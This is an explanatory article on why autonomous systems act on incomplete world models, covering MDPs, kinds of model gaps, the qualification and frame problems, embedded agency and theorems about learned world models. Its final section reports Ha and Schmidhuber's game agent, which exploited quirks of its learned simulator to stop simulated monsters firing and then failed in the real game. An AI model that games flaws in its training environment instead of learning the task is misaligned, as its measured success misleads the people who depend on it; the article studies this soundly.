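# Safety and reliability of autonomous systems that act on incomplete models

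## What a model is and how it can be incomplete

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward a goal that people have given it. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and software agents that operate other software. The system chooses its actions using a model, which is whatever it uses to represent its surroundings and predict what its actions will do. Engineers write some models by hand, as maps and rules, and train others on data. Every model of a real setting leaves things out, and sometimes the missing information would have shown that an action was dangerous or just unwelcome. For safety purposes, a model is incomplete if it omits or misstates something that bears on whether an action is acceptable.

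*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from news stories and scientific reports. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another treated the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and locked onto it. Both machines did their task, perhaps optimally given the information they had.

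### Agent, model and policy

The vacuum cleaner is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It is an agent, meaning something that observes its surroundings and picks actions. The usual formal description of its problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- States. For the vacuum cleaner, a state might record its position, its battery charge and, for each square of floor, whether the square is clean or dirty.
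- Actions, such as moving one square, sucking or returning to the dock.
- Transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A move onto thick carpet might succeed 19 times in 20 and otherwise leave the machine where it was.
- Rewards, written $R(s,a)$: a number that scores each step, say +1 for each dirty square cleaned and −0.1 for each move.

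A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps from a starting state $s_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

Every quantity in that formula comes from the model. The house itself enters only when the wheels turn.

As an invented example, suppose the planner compares two routes. One crosses all ten dirty squares in twenty moves and scores 10 − 2 = 8. The other skips a square and takes twenty-two moves, scoring 9 − 2.2 = 6.8, so the planner picks the full route. Now suppose the skipped square holds dog mess, which the model records as ordinary dirt. The full route would drag the mess over twelve more squares, and the householder would put the damage at five points a square. In the real house, the full route is therefore worth 8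 − 60 = −52, while the other is still worth 6.8. The planner searched correctly but chose the worse route because its model was wrong about that square.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one model for a household robot and another for the real kitchen where it carries out orders such as serving a heated chicken burger. The robot plans with $\mathcal{M}=\langle \mathcal{S},\mathcal{P},\mathcal{A},T\rangle$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of predicates (the kinds of fact the model can express, such as "the plate is in the fridge"), $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $T$ gives the result of each action. The kitchen follows a different model, $\mathcal{M}_{gt}$ (for "ground truth"), whose states $\mathcal{S}_{gt}$, predicates $\mathcal{P}_{gt}$ and action results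 $T_{gt}$ can cover objects, kinds of fact and effects that $\mathcal{M}$ lacks. Both models have the same action set $\mathcal{A}$, so the robot can take actions whose results its own model cannot express.

Some of these gaps are easy to notice. If the model contains no burger, no plan reaches the goal, and the robot has to look for a burger. If an attribute or an action effect is wrong, the planner can still produce a plan and the robot can carry it out. Xiao and colleagues call this a silent failure.

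Many learned systems have no separate component labelled "model". Training by trial and error can produce a policy that goes straight from observations to actions. Such a policy may still contain a world model, which is a model, usually learned, that predicts how the environment will change in response to actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and gives an algorithm that recovers an approximation of it from the policy. The proof concerns capable, general agents, and a robot vacuum cleaner's policy may contain far less. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" loosely, applying it to video generators, learned simulators and much else.

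### Five kinds of gap

The simplest way a model can be incomplete is to lack a feature or category. The vacuum cleaner's model has only the categories "clean" and "dirty", so it has to classify animal mess as one or the other.

A model has wrong dynamics when it represents the right objects but mispredicts what an action does to them. A kitchen robot may represent the microwave and its "+" button correctly but be wrong about how much heating time each press adds.

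A model may predict an undesirable effect but have no penalty for it in its reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has passed careful tests on yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but drives through a puddle at speed and soaks the people beside the road. This is the optimal action for a planner that minimises travel time.

A system can also have a wrong "belief", the technical term for its running estimate of the present state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety research on learned models, gives a hypothetical case. A robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. This could happen even if the robot's general knowledge of obstacles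 were flawless.

The last kind is a wrong model of people, animals or other machines, whose behaviour depends on what the system does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes this point about people, whose reactions change with a robot's path. Seagulls standing in a Boston street stopped self-driving cars because the cars' software treated them as obstacles to avoid and did not include the fact that a car can startle them into moving by edging forward.

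In MDP terms, a missing category is a state missing from the set of states, wrong dynamics are errors in $P$, and a missing cost is an error in $R$. A wrong belief gives the wrong $s$ to a policy that may be otherwise sound. A wrong model of others is also an error in $P$, but the error can change from day to day as people and machines change their behavior. Real incidents often combine several of these. The Florida vacuum cleaner lacked both a category for the mess and a cost for spreading it.

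### Known uncertainty, open worlds and fidelity

A model can be uncertain without being incomplete. The vacuum cleaner's model might include a 30 percent chance that the kitchen door is shut, and the planner can allow for both possibilities. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) calls such things known unknowns and contrasts them with unknown unknowns, the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture at all.

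There is good mathematics for known unknowns. Dietterich describes how a planner can maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. The resulting policy is also the best one against an adversary who may multiply the model's transition probabilities by chosen factors, so long as the product of the factors along any path stays below $\eta = 1/\alpha$. Planning for the worst tenth of outcomes therefore protects against errors of up to a factor of ten along a path. But the adversary cannot make an event possible if the model gives it zero probability, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If the model has no state for dog mess on the floor, the adversary cannot add one, so planning this way does not protect against it.

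Dietterich's own group at Oregon State University ran into this problem when it trained a vision system to sort images of stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on a separate test set, but the researchers then realised that real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier assigned every image to one of its 54 groups, so it was bound to label a twig as an insect. The researchers tried a rule that rejected low-confidence answers. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the rule rejected more than 20 percent of the insects that belonged to the 54 groups and accepted the same share of foreign objects.

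The stream is an open world, where things can happen that the designers never listed. Chess, by contrast, is a closed world, which Dietterich described in the Future of Life Institute's *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* as having a set number of variables and being perfectly known and predictable.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use. Dietterich notes that the guarantees of learning theory hold only when the training and deployment distributions are the same. A shift can make a harmless gap in a model harmful even if the model hasn't changed. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem with vacuum cleaners and the hair of people lying on the floor became known only after the product went on sale in Asia.

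Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match what happens in the real setting. It is still in short supply. A 2026 workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), names the "reality gap" between models, simulations and physical systems as a major remaining obstacle. Average fidelity is a poor guide to safety, though. A model that is right about every square of floor but one can still choose the −52 route. Wang and colleagues therefore speak of decision-critical fidelity, which covers only those distinctions and uncertainties that can change which plans are admissible, how they rank or how much margin they leave. They turn the idea into a check on two versions of a model, $M$ and $M'$:

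$$DCE(M,M')=\mathbf{1}\left[G(M,z_t,\mathcal{A}_t)\neq G(M',z_t,\mathcal{A}_t)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the system's internal state, $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of candidate plans, and $G$ lists the safety-relevant relations among those plans, such as which are feasible and which is safest. The result is 1 if swapping one model for the other changes any of those relations and 0 otherwise. Relabelling the dog mess gives 1 because it reverses the ranking of the routes. A small error in the battery's drain rate would normally give 0. The check needs a trustworthy reference model, and there is none for things that nobody listed.

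A model can also be highly accurate about its task and still misrepresent hazards. Some learned models keep only what helps to predict reward. Such a model can represent two situations identically even though they differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Wang and colleagues make this distinction between sufficiency for the task and sufficiency for safety.

### Gaps, wrong objectives and attacks

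Systems do harm for other reasons too. Dietterich lists five things that a system in a high-stakes setting must withstand: mistakes by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model, and aspects of the world missing from its model. His example of a misspecified goal is telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that took this literally could break laws and injure pedestrians.

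To tell whether a failure comes from an incomplete model or a faulty objective, one can usually ask whether the same system would have acted acceptably with a correct description of the situation. The car that took its order literally would still have endangered people even with a perfect account of every pedestrian and traffic law, because the order was only to minimize travel time. Its objective was therefore at fault. In the case of the Boston seagulls, the model was incomplete, and engineers resolved the problem by adding the missing knowledge about startling birds. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this case to argue that bad side effects do not by themselves prove that a system's objective conflicts with what its users want.

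If a correct model would not have prevented a harm, the objective is not always at fault. Wang and colleagues warn against blaming a collision on the predictive model when the fault lay in the safety cost or in the component that turns plans into commands, and that component can fail even when the model and the objective are both right. An attacker who feeds false readings to a sensor also leaves the system with a wrong model of the world, so a harm that a correct model would have prevented may still be the result of an attack. Telling accident from attack requires finding where the error came from. This affects the choice of remedy, since a safeguard that copes with random corruption may fail against an adversary who studies it and adapts.

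The test is hardest to apply when the missing item is a human preference. An engineer can check a description of a kitchen against the kitchen, and can check the depth of a puddle or the reach of its spray in the same way. But "pedestrians mind being splashed" is a fact about what people want, and in an MDP it belongs in $R$, which also encodes the objective. Leaving it out can therefore be correctly described as either an incomplete model or a wrong objective. A reasonable convention is to ask whether the designers would have agreed at once to add the preference to the objective if someone had raised it. For the puddle they presumably would have, so the omission counts as a gap in the model. If they would have refused because they wanted speed, the problem is the objective.

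Even that convention assumes that people agree, and when their preferences conflict, there is no single correct description to supply. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users differ, individually and culturally, in what they object to, and that some accept a side effect once they learn it is unavoidable, as when every road to the destination has puddles. A robot may also detect a scratch it has left on a wall but have no data showing that the scratch is unwelcome.

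In the test, "same" should mean that the goal and the planning method stay fixed while the model is allowed to grow. Otherwise the test could not apply to the insect classifier, which has no output for a twig and would have to be rebuilt before anybody could give it the correct description. In a single trained network that turns camera images into steering commands, the model, the goal and the planning method cannot be cleanly separated, so the test may have no clear answer until somebody works out what the network was predicting.

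### The research line

Researchers who tried to describe actions in logic found early on that they could not list every precondition of an action (the qualification problem) or every consequence (the ramification problem). By Dietterich's account, much of the field's work up to the mid-1980s dealt with fully known worlds such as toy blocks and chess, and from about 1980 researchers used probability to handle the uncertainties they could name. Eric Horvitz's 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was about AI in the open world, as Dietterich recalls in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discussed negative side effects, the undesired effects of an action that a system's model does not represent, and later authors reused its example of a broken vase. The printed version of Dietterich's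 own presidential address, given the same year, is *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, which concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. The overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues in *AI Magazine* (2022) starts from that conclusion, calling the incompleteness of any model, handcrafted or machine-acquired, inevitable, and then discusses the side effects that people discover only after a system is in use.

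## Why no model of a real setting is complete

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute incomplete models to the qualification problem, the ramification problem and the amount of computation required. Other writers add arguments from statistics, from the way people react to machines, and from the fact that an agent is part of the world it has to model. Some of these arguments prove that a complete model cannot exist, and others show only that one would be impractical. The distinction matters to engineers because better data and faster computers can reduce the practical obstacles.

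### Listing what an action needs and what it does

The best-known illustration of the qualification problem comes from McCarthy's (1977) *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, which takes an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle does not explain how boats work, so a program that solves it from the English text needs a rule: if a boat is at one bank, some things get in, someone propels the boat to the other bank and the things get out, then they are at the other bank. This rule is false as stated because a rowboat may leak or have no oars. An engineer can add "no leak" and "has oars" as preconditions, but however long the list grows, a critic can think of another. McCarthy imagines one who objects that a passing hawk might drop a cow turd on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

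In practice, people use the rule that a boat will get them across unless something prevents it. To use this rule, a program needs a way to conclude that nothing prevents it. McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which the program derives what obstacles it can from what it knows and assumes there are no others. If leaks and missing oars are the only obstacles it knows of, and it finds the hull sound and the oars aboard, it concludes that the boat is usable. If someone later tells it about blocked exhausts, it may have to withdraw that conclusion. A deductive conclusion never has to be withdrawn this way, since an extra premise cannot undo a proof. McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription yields only conjectures, and he thought it accounted for some of the errors of human reasoning as well as some of the successes. It lets a program act on a list of preconditions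 without completing the list.

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe a grid on which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The direct effect of driving is that the truck moves to the next cell, but the truck also leaks oil, which contaminates the cell it has just left. A beaver and a raccoon cannot cross oily cells, so a straight drive to the factory also blocks their way. This effect follows from separate facts about leaks, oil and animals, not from the meaning of "drive", and every further fact could add more effects. For example, if a stream ran across the grid, the oil might reach the fish.

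An engineer can avoid tracing every chain by writing general laws, such as "oil blocks animals", and letting the program derive the consequences. The program then needs all the relevant laws. It also needs to know what each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named the frame problem in 1969. Listing every unchanged fact, such as the factory's color after the truck drives, would be tedious, so engineers usually assume that anything no rule mentions stays as it was. This assumption leads to false predictions when a law is missing. For example, a model with no law about leaks predicts that the ground behind a leaking truck will stay clean.

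Klassen and colleagues' planners can take the oil into account, and clean up a few cells, because people wrote features for oil into the model by hand. Without those features, nobody could directly state the goal "leave no oil". The researchers see some hope in models learned from data. A general-purpose learned model might have a large vocabulary that includes facts its users never thought to mention. A planner could then detect when its plan would change those facts, but only if the learning algorithm keeps them.

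Neither problem proves that every model is incomplete. The rules of chess, for example, list every precondition and effect of a move. McCarthy's critic succeeds because a model written in terms of boats, oars and exhausts leaves out most of the physical world. A model written in terms of particles might answer the critic, but nobody could write or run one for a river crossing. Experience and the lack of any stopping point make a very strong case that nobody will finish the list of preconditions and effects for a setting described in everyday terms.

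### Counting states

Even if somebody finished the list of features, and each was a yes-or-no fact such as whether a door is open, $n$ features would give $2^n$ possible states.

| Yes-or-no features | States | Time to visit each state once, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about a second |
| 100 | about $1.27\times10^{30}$ | about 40 trillion years |

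A real kitchen has far more than a hundred such facts, and many of its properties, such as the temperature of a pan, take more than two values. Even 30 two-valued features are too many for a plain table of transition probabilities. The table needs an entry for every pair of states, so each action would need $2^{60}$ entries, or about a billion billion.

Designers can partly solve this problem with a factored MDP, in which a state is a list of feature values and the model records which features influence which. If the next value of each of 100 binary features depends on only five current values, the model needs $100\times2^5=3{,}200$ probabilities per action. That fits easily in memory, though finding the best policy can still take an impractical amount of time. The model is this small because its designers assume, for each feature, that the other 95 current values don't affect its next value.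 If one of those 100 assumptions is wrong, the compact model omits an influence that the full table would have included.

The other answer is to drop features. If a designer keeps 30 of the 100, each state of the model stands for $2^{70}$ states of the kitchen, about $1.2\times10^{21}$, and the planner has to choose the same action in all of them. That does no harm if the missing features are things like the colour of the tiles, but it could do a great deal of harm if one of them is whether a child is standing behind the door.

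The counting argument shows that a complete model would take a lot of resources, but it does not show that one is impossible. A finite list of features always gives a finite number of states, and a clever representation can sometimes describe an enormous number of them exactly. In practice, though, limited resources force designers to decide what to leave out before they have seen everything that could matter.

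### Cases that nobody has seen

Training a model on recorded experience spares engineers the work of listing preconditions, but the model then depends on what the record happens to contain. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough measure of what is missing. If $N$ observations include $N_1$ types that occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

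Suppose a company's test cars log 2,000 unusual encounters, such as a mattress in the road or a horse on the pavement, and 120 kinds of encounter appear in the log only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a kind not in the log is then 120/2,000, or 6 percent.

This works because, if the cars keep driving in the same conditions, there is no reason to expect the next entry to be less surprising than one picked at random from the log. Of the 2,000 entries, 120 are the only one of their kind, so each of those would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest.

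More driving lowers the estimate, but often slowly. If ten times as much driving brought the log to 20,000 entries, and 600 kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would fall only by half, to 3 percent.

The estimate depends on how people sort the encounters. Filing the horse with a stray cow under "large animal", for example, leaves fewer kinds that appear only once. The car may also cope with a kind of encounter that is missing from the log. If it brakes for any large object in its lane, it will cope with a sofa even if it has only encountered mattresses before. The estimate also does not distinguish harmless new kinds of encounter from lethal ones.

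Data alone cannot prove that a model covers every kind of case, even when the model does. If a kind of encounter has probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $N$ independent observations is $(1-p)^N$. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 unusual encounters has about an 82 percent chance of never appearing in the log of 2,000. More observations shrink this chance, but no finite number brings it to zero. Rare events are also the reason it takes so many miles of test driving to show that a car is safe.

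### Settings that change and people who react

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, but the mix on city streets changes. When a city reserves a lane for buses, or a new kind of electric scooter goes on sale, part of the log goes out of date. Such changes keep happening, so the model needs continual maintenance. Engineers can keep up if they notice each change and update the model before the old version does harm.

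People are harder to model because they can change their behaviour in response to the system. McCarthy listed other people first among the difficulties. A program can treat a shop clerk as a machine with known behaviour, since the clerk will hand over goods for their price. In other cases it has to work out what people want and how they will pursue it, and he added that bargaining also brings in the indeterminacies of game theory. Pedestrians who wait for a gap in traffic are about as predictable as the clerk. If they learn that a driverless car always brakes for them, they may start to step out whenever they like, and data gathered before then will no longer predict what they do.

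Even a very good model cannot always predict the reaction, because sometimes no accurate prediction exists. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the northern of two possible routes, the crew will build the southern one, and vice versa. Any map that shows a single route will therefore be false, and more information about the crew does not help.

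Game theory avoids this paradox by making predictions probabilistic. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who can predict each other would face the same paradox, but if each plays every move with probability one third, both can know this and neither gains by changing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this solution takes the players' knowledge of their world as given and does not explain how they could learn it. The impossibility also arises only when somebody can see the prediction and wants to defeat it, and few pedestrians want to defeat a car's forecast of where they will walk. For accidents without an attacker, the ordinary drift in people's habits matters more, and the limit there is again the resources needed to model it.

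### Agents smaller than their world

The most general argument applies to any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, which Demski and Garrabrant call an "embedded" agent. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and could in principle hold every detail of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so a complete model of that world would have to contain a complete model of Emmy, including the model in her head.

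A simple count gives much the same result. An agent with $b$ bits of memory has $2^b$ possible memory states. The world contains those $b$ bits and at least one other yes-or-no fact that can vary independently, so it has at least $2^{b+1}$ possible states. At least two world states must therefore share a memory state, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Adding memory does not help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

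A small agent could still have the right theory of everything. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of black and white cells in which a short rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can carry out any computation. An agent inside it could know the rule and the starting pattern and still be unable to work out in time what the pattern will become. Demski and Garrabrant allow for an agent that knows the true physics but can infer the consequences only very approximately. Knowing the physics does little for safety on its own. A robot that knows the laws of mechanics has no usable prediction about a shelf if it pulls out a box before it can compute whether the shelf will topple.

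In continual learning research, this general idea is known as the "big world hypothesis". Javed and Sutton (2024) argue that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting instead. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the hypothesis by modeling the agent as a finite machine running inside an unbounded environment, such as the Game of Life. They prove that the size of the machine's internal state limits its capacity, so some patterns of input and output are always beyond it.

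They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for agents whose goal is interactivity, which roughly means behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's own past. A vacuum cleaner has a different goal, and in a flat where nothing changed it could stop learning and still work well. Adapting forever is also hard. In a synthetic test that Lewandowski and colleagues built to measure it, the performance of their deep nonlinear network collapsed, while that of a deep linear one did not.

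A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a prior weight and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. Many guarantees for such learners assume "realizability", which means that the true environment is one of the hypotheses and has a weight above zero. An embedded agent is generally too small to store a hypothesis that describes its whole environment in detail, so the assumption fails.

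One guarantee holds even without realizability, when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. If each forecast is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the learner's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ in the set by at most $\log(1/w(h))$, where $w(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits in total, however long the learner runs. The learner therefore eventually predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still be poor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match real frequencies, and it may misjudge hidden quantities or misidentify causes. A planner that relies on those beliefs can then choose badly even though the forecasts score well.

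The embedding argument is the strongest proof so far, but also the furthest from engineering practice, because it rules out a perfect model of an entire world, which a robot does not need to clean a floor.

### Whether a model has to be complete

All of the arguments above face the same objection, that a model need only be good enough for the decisions that depend on it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* takes roughly this view when it notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. On this view, completeness is the wrong standard, and proving it unattainable does not show that any real system is unsafe.

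The objection has precise versions. State abstraction means treating a group of states as a single state. Bisimulation is a strict test for when this is safe. States $s$ and $t$ may share a group if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a)=R(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a)$$

For each action, the two states must give the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group. If every pair of grouped states meets this condition, an optimal policy for the small model is also optimal for the full one. Suppose only 12 of a kitchen's 100 yes-or-no features affect the reward, now or later. The $2^{100}$ states then shrink to at most 4,096 groups with no loss.

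Value equivalence is a weaker requirement. The model and the real setting must agree only on the sum of the expected reward and the expected value of the next state, for chosen sets of policies and ways of valuing states. Such a model could be wrong about almost everything a camera would record and still rank the plans correctly.

This answers much of the embedding argument, since a vacuum cleaner can do its job without a model of its own circuits or of the next street. It also weakens the counting argument, because designers can drop features that pass the test without loss. But it does little to solve the qualification problem. A blocked exhaust affects whether the boat will cross, so an adequate model has to include McCarthy's missing preconditions. It also has to include any unseen kind of encounter that calls for a different response from the car.

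Whether a model is adequate also depends on the task. If the reward for the car that drives through a puddle beside a pedestrian counts only travel time, bisimulation merges the states with and without the pedestrian, because they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups of states. If the reward also penalizes splashing people, the two states must stay separate. Bisimulation preserves only the distinctions that affect the reward. Klassen and colleagues observe that people used to write a planning model and its goal together, which kept the two consistent. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains or lacks, and may set a goal that its makers never considered.

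Whether a detail matters can also depend on the conditions of use. Floor colour is irrelevant to a vacuum cleaner until the manufacturer fits a drop sensor that responds to black carpet as it would to the top of a staircase. No one can run the bisimulation test on a real street, because it requires the street's true transition probabilities, and anyone who had those would already have the full model. Engineers have to estimate the probabilities from data or judge by experience, and both methods leave the problem of unseen cases unsolved.

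So the objection is correct that an incomplete model can be fully adequate. In a closed setting such as chess, people can know that a model is adequate. In an open setting, engineers may have built an adequate model, but they cannot be certain that they have.

### What competent agents must have learned

Good performance on many tasks and in many conditions may suggest that a system's model has no serious gaps. Two theorems give this inference some support and show its limits.

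The earlier one concerns changes in conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables tend to go together and what would happen if something intervened to change one of them. The paper measures performance by regret, the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible policy. When regret is small, the error in the causal model grows at most in proportion to it, and an agent with zero regret must have the exact model.

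The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decisions change. In a simplified example, a person takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 percent, and an experimenter can prevent rain. The experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability $q$, prevents rain otherwise, and tells the person $q$. If the chance of rain is $r$ without intervention, it becomes $qr$. If the person stops taking the umbrella when $q$ falls below 0.5, the experimenter can infer that $0.5r=0.2$, so $r=0.4$. An agent that decides correctly for every such mixture has shown that it knows the probability. Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes, including causes that the agent does not observe.

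The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Its decision must not alter the part of the environment that determines its utility. This excludes most robots, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The recovered model also covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility. If splashing pedestrians does not affect that utility, the agent can be perfectly robust and know nothing about splashing. Finally, Richens and Everitt note that some shifts, such as a change in the set of variables, do not fit naturally into their framework. The arrival of something that nobody listed is a change in that set.

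*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. An agent in this theorem must achieve every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, and the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

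The error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer sequences. For an agent with $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound for an event with probability 0.5 is about 0.105, so the agent's policy must reflect a probability between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

For a rare event with probability 0.001, however, the error bound is about 0.0067, more than six times the probability, so a model that treats the event as impossible is well within it. By the same formula, the theorem would rule out such a model only if the agent could handle sequences of more than 2,200 sub-goals. The paper concludes that imperfect agents, or agents with limited horizons, need not learn every low-probability transition. Many serious accidents begin with such transitions, so an agent's broad competence is weak evidence that its model represents them.

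The main theorem in the 2025 paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that the transition probabilities stay constant, which excludes streets and habits that change over time. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false when an action is irreversible, as when a robot breaks a vase that nobody can mend. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of their surroundings. A companion theorem in the 2025 paper shows that an agent need not have learned any transition probabilities if it pursues only the immediate result of its next action, so success at one-step tasks is not evidence that the agent has learned a model.

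The method can work even when its assumptions do not hold perfectly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts. These results concern average accuracy, so they do not show how accurate the model was for rare transitions.

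Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old ones. Suppose that running windscreen wipers and slippery roads always appear together in a delivery robot's town. The robot can plan perfectly there without knowing that rain causes both. But if it judges whether the road is slippery by looking at wipers, it will slow down for no reason when drivers start running them on dry days to clear dust, and it may skid when drivers leave them off in drizzle. A system can therefore complete every task its makers set in the test town and still lack the causal knowledge it needs in the next one.

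Both theorems make accurate models more important, because they show that a system cannot be generally competent without one. *General agents contain world models* also argues that the openness and complexity of real settings, together with limited data, restrict how well anyone can learn a model, and therefore how widely an agent can be competent. Where nobody can learn the dynamics well enough in advance, there is no guarantee that the agent will achieve long sequences of goals, and it will have to do some of its learning after deployment, only as fast as the real setting responds.

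## A game agent trained inside its own learned simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game, trained an agent only inside the imitation, and then moved the agent to the real game. Some of their agents scored almost perfectly in the imitation but slightly worse than random play in the real game. They could measure how much of an agent's success carried over because they could run the real game as often as they liked.

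### How the simulator and the agent learned

The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a version of the 1993 shooter Doom built for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay where it is. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

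The procedure had six steps:

1. An agent that acted at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded the frames and actions.
2. A network called V learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the picture.
3. A second network, M, learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers, the action and a running memory of the game. Its prediction was a probability distribution, because a monster may or may not fire.
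4. The researchers turned M into a simulator. They drew a sample from its prediction, treated the sample as the next frame and fed it back in.
5. A very small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers learned to choose actions in the simulator. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions at a time, scored each by its average survival over 16 simulated games, and used the scores to generate the next 64.
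6. The researchers tested the finished controller in the real game.

The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), confirms that the agent never trained in the real game, which only supplied the recordings of random play.

M learned from those recordings to move the agent when the controller chose to move, stop it at the walls, and keep several fireballs on course at once. It did not reliably track the number of monsters.

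### Behaviour that worked only in the simulator

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements wouldn't work in Doom, but they prolonged survival in the simulator, and the evolutionary algorithm selected only for survival.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. The controller could reach situations unlike any in the training data, where M's predictions were wrong. It also received M's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

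The researchers then varied the temperature $\tau$, which controls how random M's samples are. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
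| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Suppose M gives odds of 9 to 1 against a fireball. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ changes the odds to $9^{1/\tau}$ to 1. At a temperature of 1, a fireball forms one time in ten, as M learned. At 0.1, the odds are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so the monsters almost never fire. This matches what Ha and Schmidhuber saw at that setting, where the monsters did not fire whatever the agent did. A controller could get a near-perfect score there without learning to dodge.

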